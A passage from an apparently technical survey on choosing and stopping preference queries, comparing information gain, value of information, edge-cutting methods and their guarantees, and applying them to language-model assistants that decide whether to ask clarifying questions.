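A fixed list of queries 1 and 2A provides 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits, the most any fixed pair can provide. A robot that waits for the first answer can choose to ask 2A only when the group is A, so it always gets 2 bits from two questions. Because the expected gain from 2A can rise from 0.5 bits to 1 after the first answer, information gain is not adaptive submodular, and Golovin and Krause's theorem does not apply to it.

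This failure can also occur without noise. In the earlier example with ten kinds of user, the query provides 0.47 bits at first and 1 bit when only two kinds remain.

Greedy selection can do well even with a score that fails the condition. In the group-and-taste example, a robot using information gain asks query 1 first, because it provides 1 bit, and then the right version of query 2, and no plan does better. Volume removal meets the condition but gives all three queries the same score, 0.5. It still gives 2B a score of 0.5 when the robot knows that the group is A, although the answer would be random.

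Information gain also has some guarantees. With noise-free two-way comparisons, it ranks queries exactly as volume removal does, so the same limit on the number of questions applies. For noisy answers, Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, cite a 2015 result that greedy information gain is near-optimal under certain conditions if the answers are independent once the target is known. The target is whatever the score measures information about. The standard choice model satisfies this independence condition when the target is all the weights. It generally doesn't when the target is the best action, because people with the same best action can have different weights, so one answer can still help predict another.

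### When no single answer has any value

Value of information can be zero for each query alone even when two queries together are valuable. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of +1 if two unknown bits match and −1 if they don't, while a safe action gives 0. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Learning one bit leaves the chance of a match at one half, so the risky action is still worth 0 on average and the answer has no value. Learning both bits lets the robot take the risky action only when they match, which raises its expected reward to 0.5.

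A robot that asks only when one-step value of information is positive would therefore never ask about either bit. Ordinary information gain scores each bit at 1, so a robot using it would ask about both. Targeted information gain also fails here, because one bit alone provides no information about which action is best.

A weighted sum of features cannot express this payoff, because it depends on a combination of two facts. But one-step value of information can also fail with a weighted sum. Suppose a new route's reward, relative to the usual route, starts at −1.5 for everyone. It rises or falls by 1 depending on whether the user likes the route's speed, and by another 1 depending on whether they like its scenery. If the two tastes are independent and evenly split, only a quarter of users would benefit from the new route, by 0.5 each, so learning both tastes is worth 0.125. One favourable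 answer raises the new route's expected reward only from −1.5 to −0.5, so the robot would still take the usual route, and each question alone is worth nothing. Targeted information gain does better here, because either question provides 0.31 bits about which route is best.

Planning two questions ahead would solve both examples, but the robot would have to evaluate pairs of questions instead of single ones.

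### A case that defeats both decision-focused scores

Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, constructed a family of problems in which the shortfall grows without limit. In one version, a robot has to find which of 1,024 equally likely settings a person prefers. Each setting has a ten-digit binary number. There is also a hidden key, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the robot can ask four kinds of question:

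- What is the key?
- Does a particular digit of the preferred setting's number equal the key?
- Is one particular setting the preferred one?
- A dummy question that everyone answers in the same way.

The robot can find the setting with 11 questions by asking for the key and then asking about each digit. But the key alone gives no information about the setting, and neither does comparing a digit with the key while the key is unknown. Those questions therefore score zero on both targeted information gain and value of information. Only questions about individual settings score above zero, so a robot using either score tries the settings one at a time and needs about 512 questions on average.

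Ordinary information gain solves this problem in 11 questions, because the key and each digit comparison provide one full bit of information about the setting and key together. It can do much worse on a simpler problem from the same paper, which has 1,000 equally likely candidates and one question for each, asking whether that candidate is the true one. The last candidate calls for one action and all the others call for another, so asking about the last candidate is enough to choose the right action. Information gain and volume removal give all 1,000 questions the same score, and a robot that breaks ties in the wrong order needs about 500 questions. Targeted information gain and value of information both select the question about the last candidate first.

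### Edge cutting

Golovin and colleagues propose a score that handles both problems. The algorithm, called edge cutting, works as follows when answers are noise-free:

1. Group the candidate users by the action that is best for them.
2. Draw an edge between every two candidates in different groups. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
3. Ask the query whose answer should cut the most weight. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two candidates.
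4. Stop when no edges remain, because every remaining candidate then calls for the same action.

In the running example, edges connect users who like speed with users who don't, and their total weight is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. S cuts all of it. L cuts only 0.12, because either answer rules out half of each group and leaves a weight of 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 uncut, so the robot asks S and stops.

L gets credit for eliminating candidates, even though it doesn't help the robot choose an action. Giving credit this way also solves the problem with the key. Either the key or a digit comparison rules out one of the two versions of every setting, which cuts three quarters of the edge weight, while a question about one setting cuts very little. The robot then needs only 11 questions.

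Edge cutting scores questions by how much they help identify the best action, regardless of the stakes. If the robot must also choose between the two mugs from earlier, M cuts 0.29, L cuts 0.25 and S cuts 0.20. The robot therefore asks M, the mug question, first, although knowing that preference is worth only 0.005. It asks S second and then stops, so the order would matter only if the person gave up after one question.

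Because edge weight is adaptive submodular, Golovin and colleagues concluded that edge cutting needs at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many questions as the best plan. But their proof uses the theorem that Nan and Saligrama showed to be flawed, and Golovin and Krause now describe the guarantee as squared-logarithmic. For the 2,048 combinations of setting and key, squaring the bound raises the factor from about 16 to about 264.

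### Adding human error

To allow for mistakes, Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of a candidate and a pattern of errors as a separate noise-free candidate. Two copies of the same user, one of whom answers the third question wrongly, belong to the same group if they lead to the same decision. The proof still works, but the guarantee becomes very weak because some patterns are extremely unlikely. With 20 questions and a 5% chance of error on each, the least likely pattern has probability 0.05²⁰. Even without the square, the bound is more than 120 times the number of questions the best plan needs, although only 20 questions are available.

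EffECXtive is a faster approximation that scores a question by the expected fall in 1 − Σp², where p is the probability of each hypothesis. One experiment tested it on finding which of four economic theories explains a person's choices between lotteries. Across 1,000 simulated people who answered with softmax noise, EffECXtive identified the right theory significantly more often than information gain, which beat random questions. Value of information and volume removal did significantly worse than random. Value of information probably did poorly because one noisy answer rarely changes which theory is most probable, so many questions have a value of zero. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive.

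A more direct way to handle noise is to multiply an edge's weight by the probabilities that its two candidates would give the observed answer, instead of cutting the edge. Chen and colleagues show that this can reward useless questions. In their example, three candidates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and only the third calls for a different decision. A question that everyone answers at random reduces the weight by 0.18, while a noise-free question that singles out the first candidate reduces it by only 0.112. Volume removal can likewise reward useless questions that compare identical clips.

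For each candidate, the ECED algorithm first divides the probability of every answer by that of the most likely answer, so a candidate loses weight only if the person gives a less likely answer. It then subtracts an offset to make uninformative questions score zero, much as information gain subtracts the person's own uncertainty.

ECED's guarantee compares it with the best plan that achieves a lower error rate. The guarantee assumes that each question has two possible answers and an error rate that is the same for every user. The softmax model breaks the second assumption because its error rates also depend on the user's weights. The bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the error rate of the noisiest question, so a question that people get wrong 45% of the time multiplies it by 100. In a simulated test with pairwise comparisons and 20 possible targets, ECED still made fewer errors than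 targeted information gain, value of information and the simple weight reduction.

### When several actions are good enough

Edge cutting assigns each candidate one best action, but a person may be happy with several. Suppose film 1 suits users A and B, film 2 suits B and C, and film 3 suits A and C. Each pair of users has a film in common, so no pair needs an edge. But no film suits all three, so the system still has to ask a question.

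*Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) solves this with hyperedges, which can connect more than two candidates. The algorithm groups candidates who accept the same actions, then draws a hyperedge around every set of k groups with no acceptable action in common. A group may appear more than once in a set. Each hyperedge's weight is the product of its groups' probabilities, and the algorithm asks the question expected to cut the most weight. In the film example, k is 3. When each candidate accepts only one action, k is 2 and the method reduces to edge cutting.

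The method was tested on 1,682 films in overlapping categories. A simulated user had one target film and, from each pair the system showed, always chose the film closer to the target. The system stopped when one category contained every film that could still be the target. The table shows the average number of questions.

| Method | 8 categories, each film in 2 | 12 categories, each film in 4 |
|---|---|---|
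| Hyperedge cutting | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Edge cutting, each film placed in one of its categories | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Volume removal over individual films | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Value of information | 10.3 | 8.8 |

Because the answers were noise-free and two-way, the volume removal figures also apply to information gain about the target film. Value of information did worst, even though it was the only one of the four scores that directly measured the chance of recommending an acceptable category.

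In a second test, a simulated robot had to press a microwave button without knowing exactly where the microwave was. It could move its hand until it touched something, then choose among 50 ways of pushing. Value of information did about as well as hyperedge cutting, and both beat the other methods. Two or three touches were usually enough, so planning only one step ahead had little chance to go wrong. Javdani and colleagues expect value of information to do worse over longer series.

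Their guarantee replaces the 2 in edge cutting's bound with k and relies on the same flawed theorem. Computation also grows exponentially with k in the worst case. In the film test, raising k from 2 to 5 increased the running time from 0.026 seconds to almost two minutes.

Two sampled neural networks rarely make exactly the same predictions, so grouping them by exact agreement is impractical. In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) count a pair of networks only if their predictions differ on enough examples. They lower this threshold as the networks become more accurate, so the questions first separate very different models and later separate more similar ones.

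### Settling every comparison

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study a different goal, in which a program must learn which of two language-model responses people prefer for every pair in a fixed collection. For each pair, it keeps an estimate of the difference in reward and a margin of error. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

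margin of error − |estimated difference|

If the program estimates one difference as 3 ± 2 and another as 0.2 ± 0.5, the scores are −1 and 0.3. It selects the second pair because the first estimate already shows which response is better. A rule based only on the margin of error would select the first pair.

Zhao and Jun prove that the new rule can need far fewer answers than the margin-only rule. Suppose there are d pairs with unrelated features, and the difference in reward is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the margin-only rule needs d/ε² answers and the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200.

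Zhao and Jun also give a non-greedy algorithm. The main term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of a lower bound for any equally reliable method. That constant is about 2.8 if rewards differ by at most 3, and about 51 if they differ by at most 6. But the other terms can be much larger. With four features, ten pairs and a 5% allowed chance of failure, the formula for the initial phase alone gives more than 300,000 answers. Zhao and Jun report that their methods outperformed existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

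Their goal counts every pair equally, so the program uses the most answers where the choice matters least. If ε were 0.01 in the example with 100 pairs, about 10,000 of the 10,100 answers would go to one pair, and getting that pair wrong would lower the reward by only 0.01.

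## Can an information score say when to stop asking?

An information score alone cannot determine when to stop asking. A robot should stop when further questions would take more of the user's time and effort than they are worth. Information gain is measured in bits, so a stopping rule must set how much time and effort each bit is worth, and the right value depends on the decision. A rule that looks only one question ahead can also stop too early, whatever value it gives each bit.

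### Subtracting a cost from information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed a stopping rule alongside their information-gain score in 2019. They give each query a cost c(Q), which can reflect how long the user takes to answer, how many similar questions the user has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The robot finds the query with the highest value of

IG(Q) − c(Q)

It asks that query if the value is zero or more. If every query scores below zero, it stops.

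Suppose every question in the running example carries a penalty of 0.5 bits. L scores 0.5, S scores 0.22 and T scores −0.5, so the robot asks L, then S, and stops. If the penalty rises to 0.8 bits, L scores 0.2 and S scores −0.08. The robot then asks L, about lifts and ramps, and stops without asking S, the only question that could change what it does.

Bıyık and colleagues state a theorem that stopping is optimal if and only if the best score is negative. "Optimal" here means achieving the highest expected total of information minus cost. The proof has two halves:

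1. Suppose every query scores below zero, and take any list of questions. On average, the answers to earlier questions never make a later question on the list more informative. The list therefore provides at most the sum of what each question would provide if the robot asked it first. Each of those amounts is less than the question's cost, so the whole list costs more than it provides.
2. Suppose some query scores zero or more. Asking it and then stopping is at least as good as stopping now.

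The rule would not work with volume removal, because identical clips always score 0.5 however much the robot has learned. At any constant cost below 0.5, the robot would never stop asking.

### When no single question pays but a series does

The first half of the proof covers only lists that the robot fixes in advance. A robot that chooses its second question after hearing the first answer can do better, as in the earlier example with a group and a taste. Suppose query 1 reveals the user's group and costs 1.05, and queries 2A and 2B each reveal the taste of users in one group and cost 0.6.

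| Plan | Information (bits) | Cost | Information minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Query 2A or 2B | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.10 |
| Queries 1 and 2A, whatever the first answer | 1.5 | 1.65 | −0.15 |
| Query 1, then the version that matches the group | 2 | 1.65 | 0.35 |

Each query on its own scores below zero, so under the rule the robot stops at once. But asking query 1 and then the matching query gains 0.35, so stopping is not optimal. The theorem is therefore false for a robot that adapts its questions to the answers.

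The counterexample still works when every question costs the same and the answers are noiseless. Suppose a lamp has ten settings, the user is equally likely to want each of them, and the robot can only ask whether a particular setting is the right one. The first question provides 0.47 bits. If every question costs 0.55, the first one scores −0.08, so the rule stops the robot before it asks anything. But a robot that tried the settings one at a time would gain all 3.32 bits in an average of 5.4 questions, at an average cost of 2.97. The gain exceeds the cost because the robot can stop as soon as the user says yes. A fixed list of nine questions would provide the same 3.32 bits but cost 4.95.

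The second half of the proof does hold for adaptive robots. So if the choice model and the costs are right, a robot that follows the rule never asks too many questions by the rule's own standard, but it may ask too few.

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, keep the same objective, information minus cost, and give a stopping condition that accounts for later questions. For a given way of choosing experiments, the experimenter should stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing. In the group-and-taste example, the matching query is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 once the robot knows the group. Continuing before query 1 is therefore worth −0.05 + 0.4 = 0.35 and stopping is worth 0, so the robot asks.

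This condition is harder to apply because the value of continuing depends on choices the robot has not yet made. Cheng and Huan train one program to choose experiments and another to estimate the value of continuing. Early in training, the first program chooses poor experiments, so the second estimates that continuing is worthless. The system can then stop too soon and never learn to choose better experiments. Cheng and Huan avoid this by forcing the system to continue at first and gradually letting it stop. In their tests, which included locating the source of a contaminant, the method helped most when later experiments depended strongly on earlier ones. They did not test it on preference queries.

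### How Bıyık and colleagues tested their rule

The tests used the same four simulated systems as the comparison with volume removal. The researchers chose a cost that favours clips that differ mainly in one feature:

c(Q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

To set the constant ε, they simulated 100 users and found when each user's alignment had stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They recorded the ε that would make the best score zero at that point for each user, then used the average for 100 new simulated users. In all four systems, the robot stopped asking close to when its accumulated information minus cost peaked. This was also true when every question had a constant cost of ε.

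This is weak evidence that the rule stops at the right time for a user. The test measured success by the same total that the rule is designed to maximise. The constant also came from the point where learning levelled off, not from anything about the user's time. Patient and impatient users would therefore get the same number of questions on average. Finding that point requires the true weights, which a designer has for simulated users but not for real ones.

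The cost formula also adds feature differences to bits. If two clips differ by 2 units in speed and by no more than 0.5 in any other feature, the formula subtracts 1.5 from the cost, which is more than the bits of information any two-way comparison can provide. This reduction does not shrink as the robot learns, so the robot can stop only if ε is larger than the biggest reduction in its pool of queries.

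### What is a bit worth?

Suppose answering a question lowers the user's utility by 0.1, on the scale where moving fast is worth +1 or −6. Value of information is on the same scale, so the robot can subtract the 0.1 directly. This leaves S worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and L worth −0.1, so the robot asks S and stops. A robot that uses information gain must first convert bits into utility, and the table shows the results for different conversion rates.

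| Price of one bit | Questions the robot asks | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.10 | none | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.14 | L | −0.10 |
| above 0.14 | L and S | 0.60 |
| Value of information, no price needed | S | 0.70 |

No price makes the robot ask S alone, because L provides more bits. One unnecessary question does little harm, but a user may have many tastes that the robot can never act on. If there are twenty questions like L, any price high enough to make the robot ask S makes it ask all 21. Together they cost 2.1 and improve the decision by 0.8, so the robot would do better to ask nothing.

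The value per bit also changes for a single question as the robot's belief changes. When half of users like speed, S is worth 0.5 per bit. When 86% do, it is worth about 1.4 per bit, and when 95% do, about 1. Multiplying all the stakes by ten would multiply these values by ten without changing the number of bits. A fixed value per bit is right only in special cases, such as when the robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the user's actual kind.

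Designers deal with this problem by adding a tunable parameter. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) includes an information-gain baseline for a robot that can request either preferences or demonstrations of skills. Its formula multiplies each request's cost by a scale factor that serves only to make costs comparable with information.

Information gain can justify stopping without a price when there is almost nothing left to learn. The earlier ceiling on value, R · √(IG / 2), also applies to a whole series of questions if IG is the total information they could provide. If that ceiling is below the cost of one question, no series is worth asking. But this rule is extremely cautious. Suppose only the user's taste for speed is unknown, R is 7 and a question costs 0.1. The rule lets the robot stop only once the chance that the user dislikes speed is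 below about 1 in 27,000, whereas by value of information, S stops being worthwhile at 1 in 60.

### Dividing by the cost

Another approach is to divide the expected gain by the cost and take the action with the highest ratio. Burnat (2026), in *QUIVER*, does this for design problems with several objectives, where a program has to find good designs and also learn how the user trades one objective off against another. At each step the program can do one of three things:

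- evaluate a new design, at a cost of 5
- ask the user to compare two designs, at a cost of 1
- ask how much one objective would have to change to make two designs equally good, at a cost of 1.15

The last figure comes from an experiment with 83 roofing professionals, who needed about 15% more time and effort for such adjustments than for comparisons. The program therefore chooses an adjustment over a comparison only if it provides at least 15% more information. This choice doesn't require an exchange rate between information and effort, since both gains are in bits.

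The ratio of gain to cost ranks actions but doesn't determine when to stop. A positive gain divided by a cost is always positive, so a ratio rule keeps choosing actions until the budget runs out. In Burnat's experiments the budget was 500 units. With a budget of 1.65, the rule would handle the group-and-taste example well, because the highest ratio belongs to query 1 at first and to the matching query afterwards. But someone still has to decide whether 2 bits are worth spending 1.65.

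The units problem arises again when the program compares questions with evaluations. Burnat measures the gain from a question in bits and the gain from an evaluation in utility, and argues that the ratios are comparable because both gains are proxies for lower regret. But if the designer expressed all utilities in units ten times smaller, and adjusted the choice model to match, the ratios for evaluations would be ten times as large and those for questions would stay the same.

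On the hardest of four test problems, QUIVER ended with an average regret of 2.82, which is 25% lower than the 3.77 for a program that asked no questions. Programs restricted to one kind of question averaged 3.90. QUIVER's average comes from only five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.4, and the simulated users' utility was a weighted sum, as the program assumes. None of the alternatives scored questions by value of information, so the experiment does not show how much worse decisions are when questions are scored in bits instead. Burnat acknowledges that entropy may miss part of what makes a decision good.

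### Stopping by value of information

Vendrov and colleagues note that value of information can also determine when to stop asking, and Myers and colleagues used it that way in their simulated car. Researchers have recently applied the same idea to assistants built on language models, which often have to decide whether to act on a vague request or ask what the user meant.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the assistant ask the question with the highest value minus cost, and act when no question's value exceeds its cost. A common alternative is to ask until the assistant's confidence in its best guess passes a threshold, but the right threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose one more question would settle the matter at a cost of 0.1. If a correct guess is worth 1, the assistant should ask only when its confidence is below 90%. The threshold rises to 99% if a correct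 guess is worth 10.

Dong and colleagues tested this on two versions of 20 Questions, flight recommendations and online shopping. In 20 Questions, a correct guess was worth 1 when the assistant had to identify one of 100 animals, and 10 when it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases. Across 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18. None of the alternatives used information gain.

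### The two scores inside one assistant

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make the missing comparison by running both scores inside the same assistant. Their method, REVOIR, works as follows:

1. A language model lists five things the user might mean. It rates how well each fits the conversation so far, and the ratings become probabilities.
2. The model drafts the best answer it can give now and estimates how well that answer would serve each of the five possible users. The average is the value of acting.
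3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each one, it imagines the reply of each possible user, updates the probabilities, drafts a new answer and rates it. The average rating, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
4. The assistant asks the best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise gives its answer.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of acting also includes the expected benefit of that correction. A message has no penalty within a word budget, and the penalty rises to 1 at twice the budget. With a budget of 100 words, a 150-word question has a penalty of 0.5. The budget applies to each message separately, so it does not directly limit the number of questions.

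REIGN, the information-gain version, uses the same beliefs, questions and costs. Only the reward differs: it is the fall in entropy instead of the improvement in the answer. To put entropy on the same scale as the costs, the researchers divide it by its maximum and score complete certainty as 1 and complete uncertainty as 0. With five possibilities the maximum is 2.32 bits, so a one-bit fall in entropy adds 0.43 to the reward. With ten possibilities it would add 0.30. The reward for each bit therefore depends on how many possibilities the designer tells the model to list.

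One of their example requests is "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th St*?", which could mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. If the two are equally likely, asking which film the user means provides 1 bit of information. Asking would benefit an assistant that can name only one actor but not one that can name both in a sentence, even though the question provides 1 bit in either case.

The main test used 380 such requests, each with a hidden meaning. One language model played the user, and another rated the final answer's correctness from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when the conversation ended with the assistant's answer.

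| Word budget (assistant / user) | Questions, REVOIR | Correctness, REVOIR | Questions, REIGN | Correctness, REIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 50 | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.96 | 0.526 |
| 200 / 100 | 3.95 | 0.544 | 5.32 | 0.540 |
| 300 / 150 | 5.18 | 0.550 | 8.18 | 0.529 |
| 400 / 200 | 5.57 | 0.553 | 9.06 | 0.536 |

At the smallest budget, the two methods asked about the same number of questions. As the budget grew, REIGN asked many more, but its answers did not steadily improve. At the largest budget, it came close to the limit of ten questions per conversation.

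The value REIGN assigns to information helps explain this. The model scored 0.495 when it answered without asking questions, and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. By that rough measure, removing all uncertainty about the request would improve correctness by about 0.12. REIGN counts it as an improvement of up to 1, about eight times too much.

A lower price would have reduced the number of questions, but the designer would have to find it by trial and error. Another baseline asks until the entropy falls below a threshold, which the researchers similarly tuned for each model and setting. The best thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, on a scale where 0 is complete uncertainty and 1 is certainty.

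### When the user can correct mistakes

In a second version of the test, the simulated user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. This makes questions less valuable, because a wrong answer is no longer final. At the largest budget, REVOIR's question count fell from 5.57 to 2.58, with 1.27 corrections. REIGN's fell from 9.06 to 8.53, with 1.67 corrections, so its total of questions and corrections rose.

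REIGN's best result in this setting was slightly more accurate than REVOIR's, at 0.577 against 0.569. But it needed 6.91 clarifications, counting both questions and corrections, while REVOIR needed 3.63. The extra accuracy is worthwhile only if the user values avoiding a clarification at less than about 0.002 points of correctness.

### How far these results go

The difference in the number of questions is much clearer than the difference in answer quality, which never exceeded about 0.03 at the same budget in either setting. Nine people checked parts of the evaluation. When they preferred one of two answers, they agreed with the model's ratings in 41 of 57 cases, and in another 39 cases they thought the answers equally good. They agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections, so real users might correct the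 assistant less often than the simulated user did. The ratings also did not penalise long answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when it reasoned before answering, outscored all the question-asking methods by listing several interpretations in one reply.

A method that doesn't explicitly calculate value also scored higher than REVOIR in one comparison. It generates 20 possible replies, takes a majority vote on whether to ask or answer, and picks the best reply from the winning side. With Llama-3.1-8B, it reached a correctness of 0.564 with 5.63 questions, while REVOIR's best was 0.553 with 5.57 questions. However, it processed more than three times as much text as REVOIR, and with 5, 10 or 15 replies it scored between 0.545 and 0.553.

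Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested REVOIR on simulated household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone who wants non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of a new user's preferences with 2.0 questions on average. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 42.9% with 9.5 questions, and one that always asked satisfied 50.8% with 22.4. An assistant can therefore do well with few questions, but the researchers report no information-gain baseline for this task.

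REVOIR looks only one question ahead, a limitation its designers acknowledge. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) likewise points out that a question with little value of its own may be worth asking if its answer makes a later question useful. Measuring a question's value in utility does not solve this problem and can make it worse. In the earlier example of two bits that must match, a one-step rule based on value of information stops if asking a question reduces utility at all. If each question reduces utility by 0.2, a robot that values each bit of information at 0.3 asks both questions and ends up 0.1 better off.
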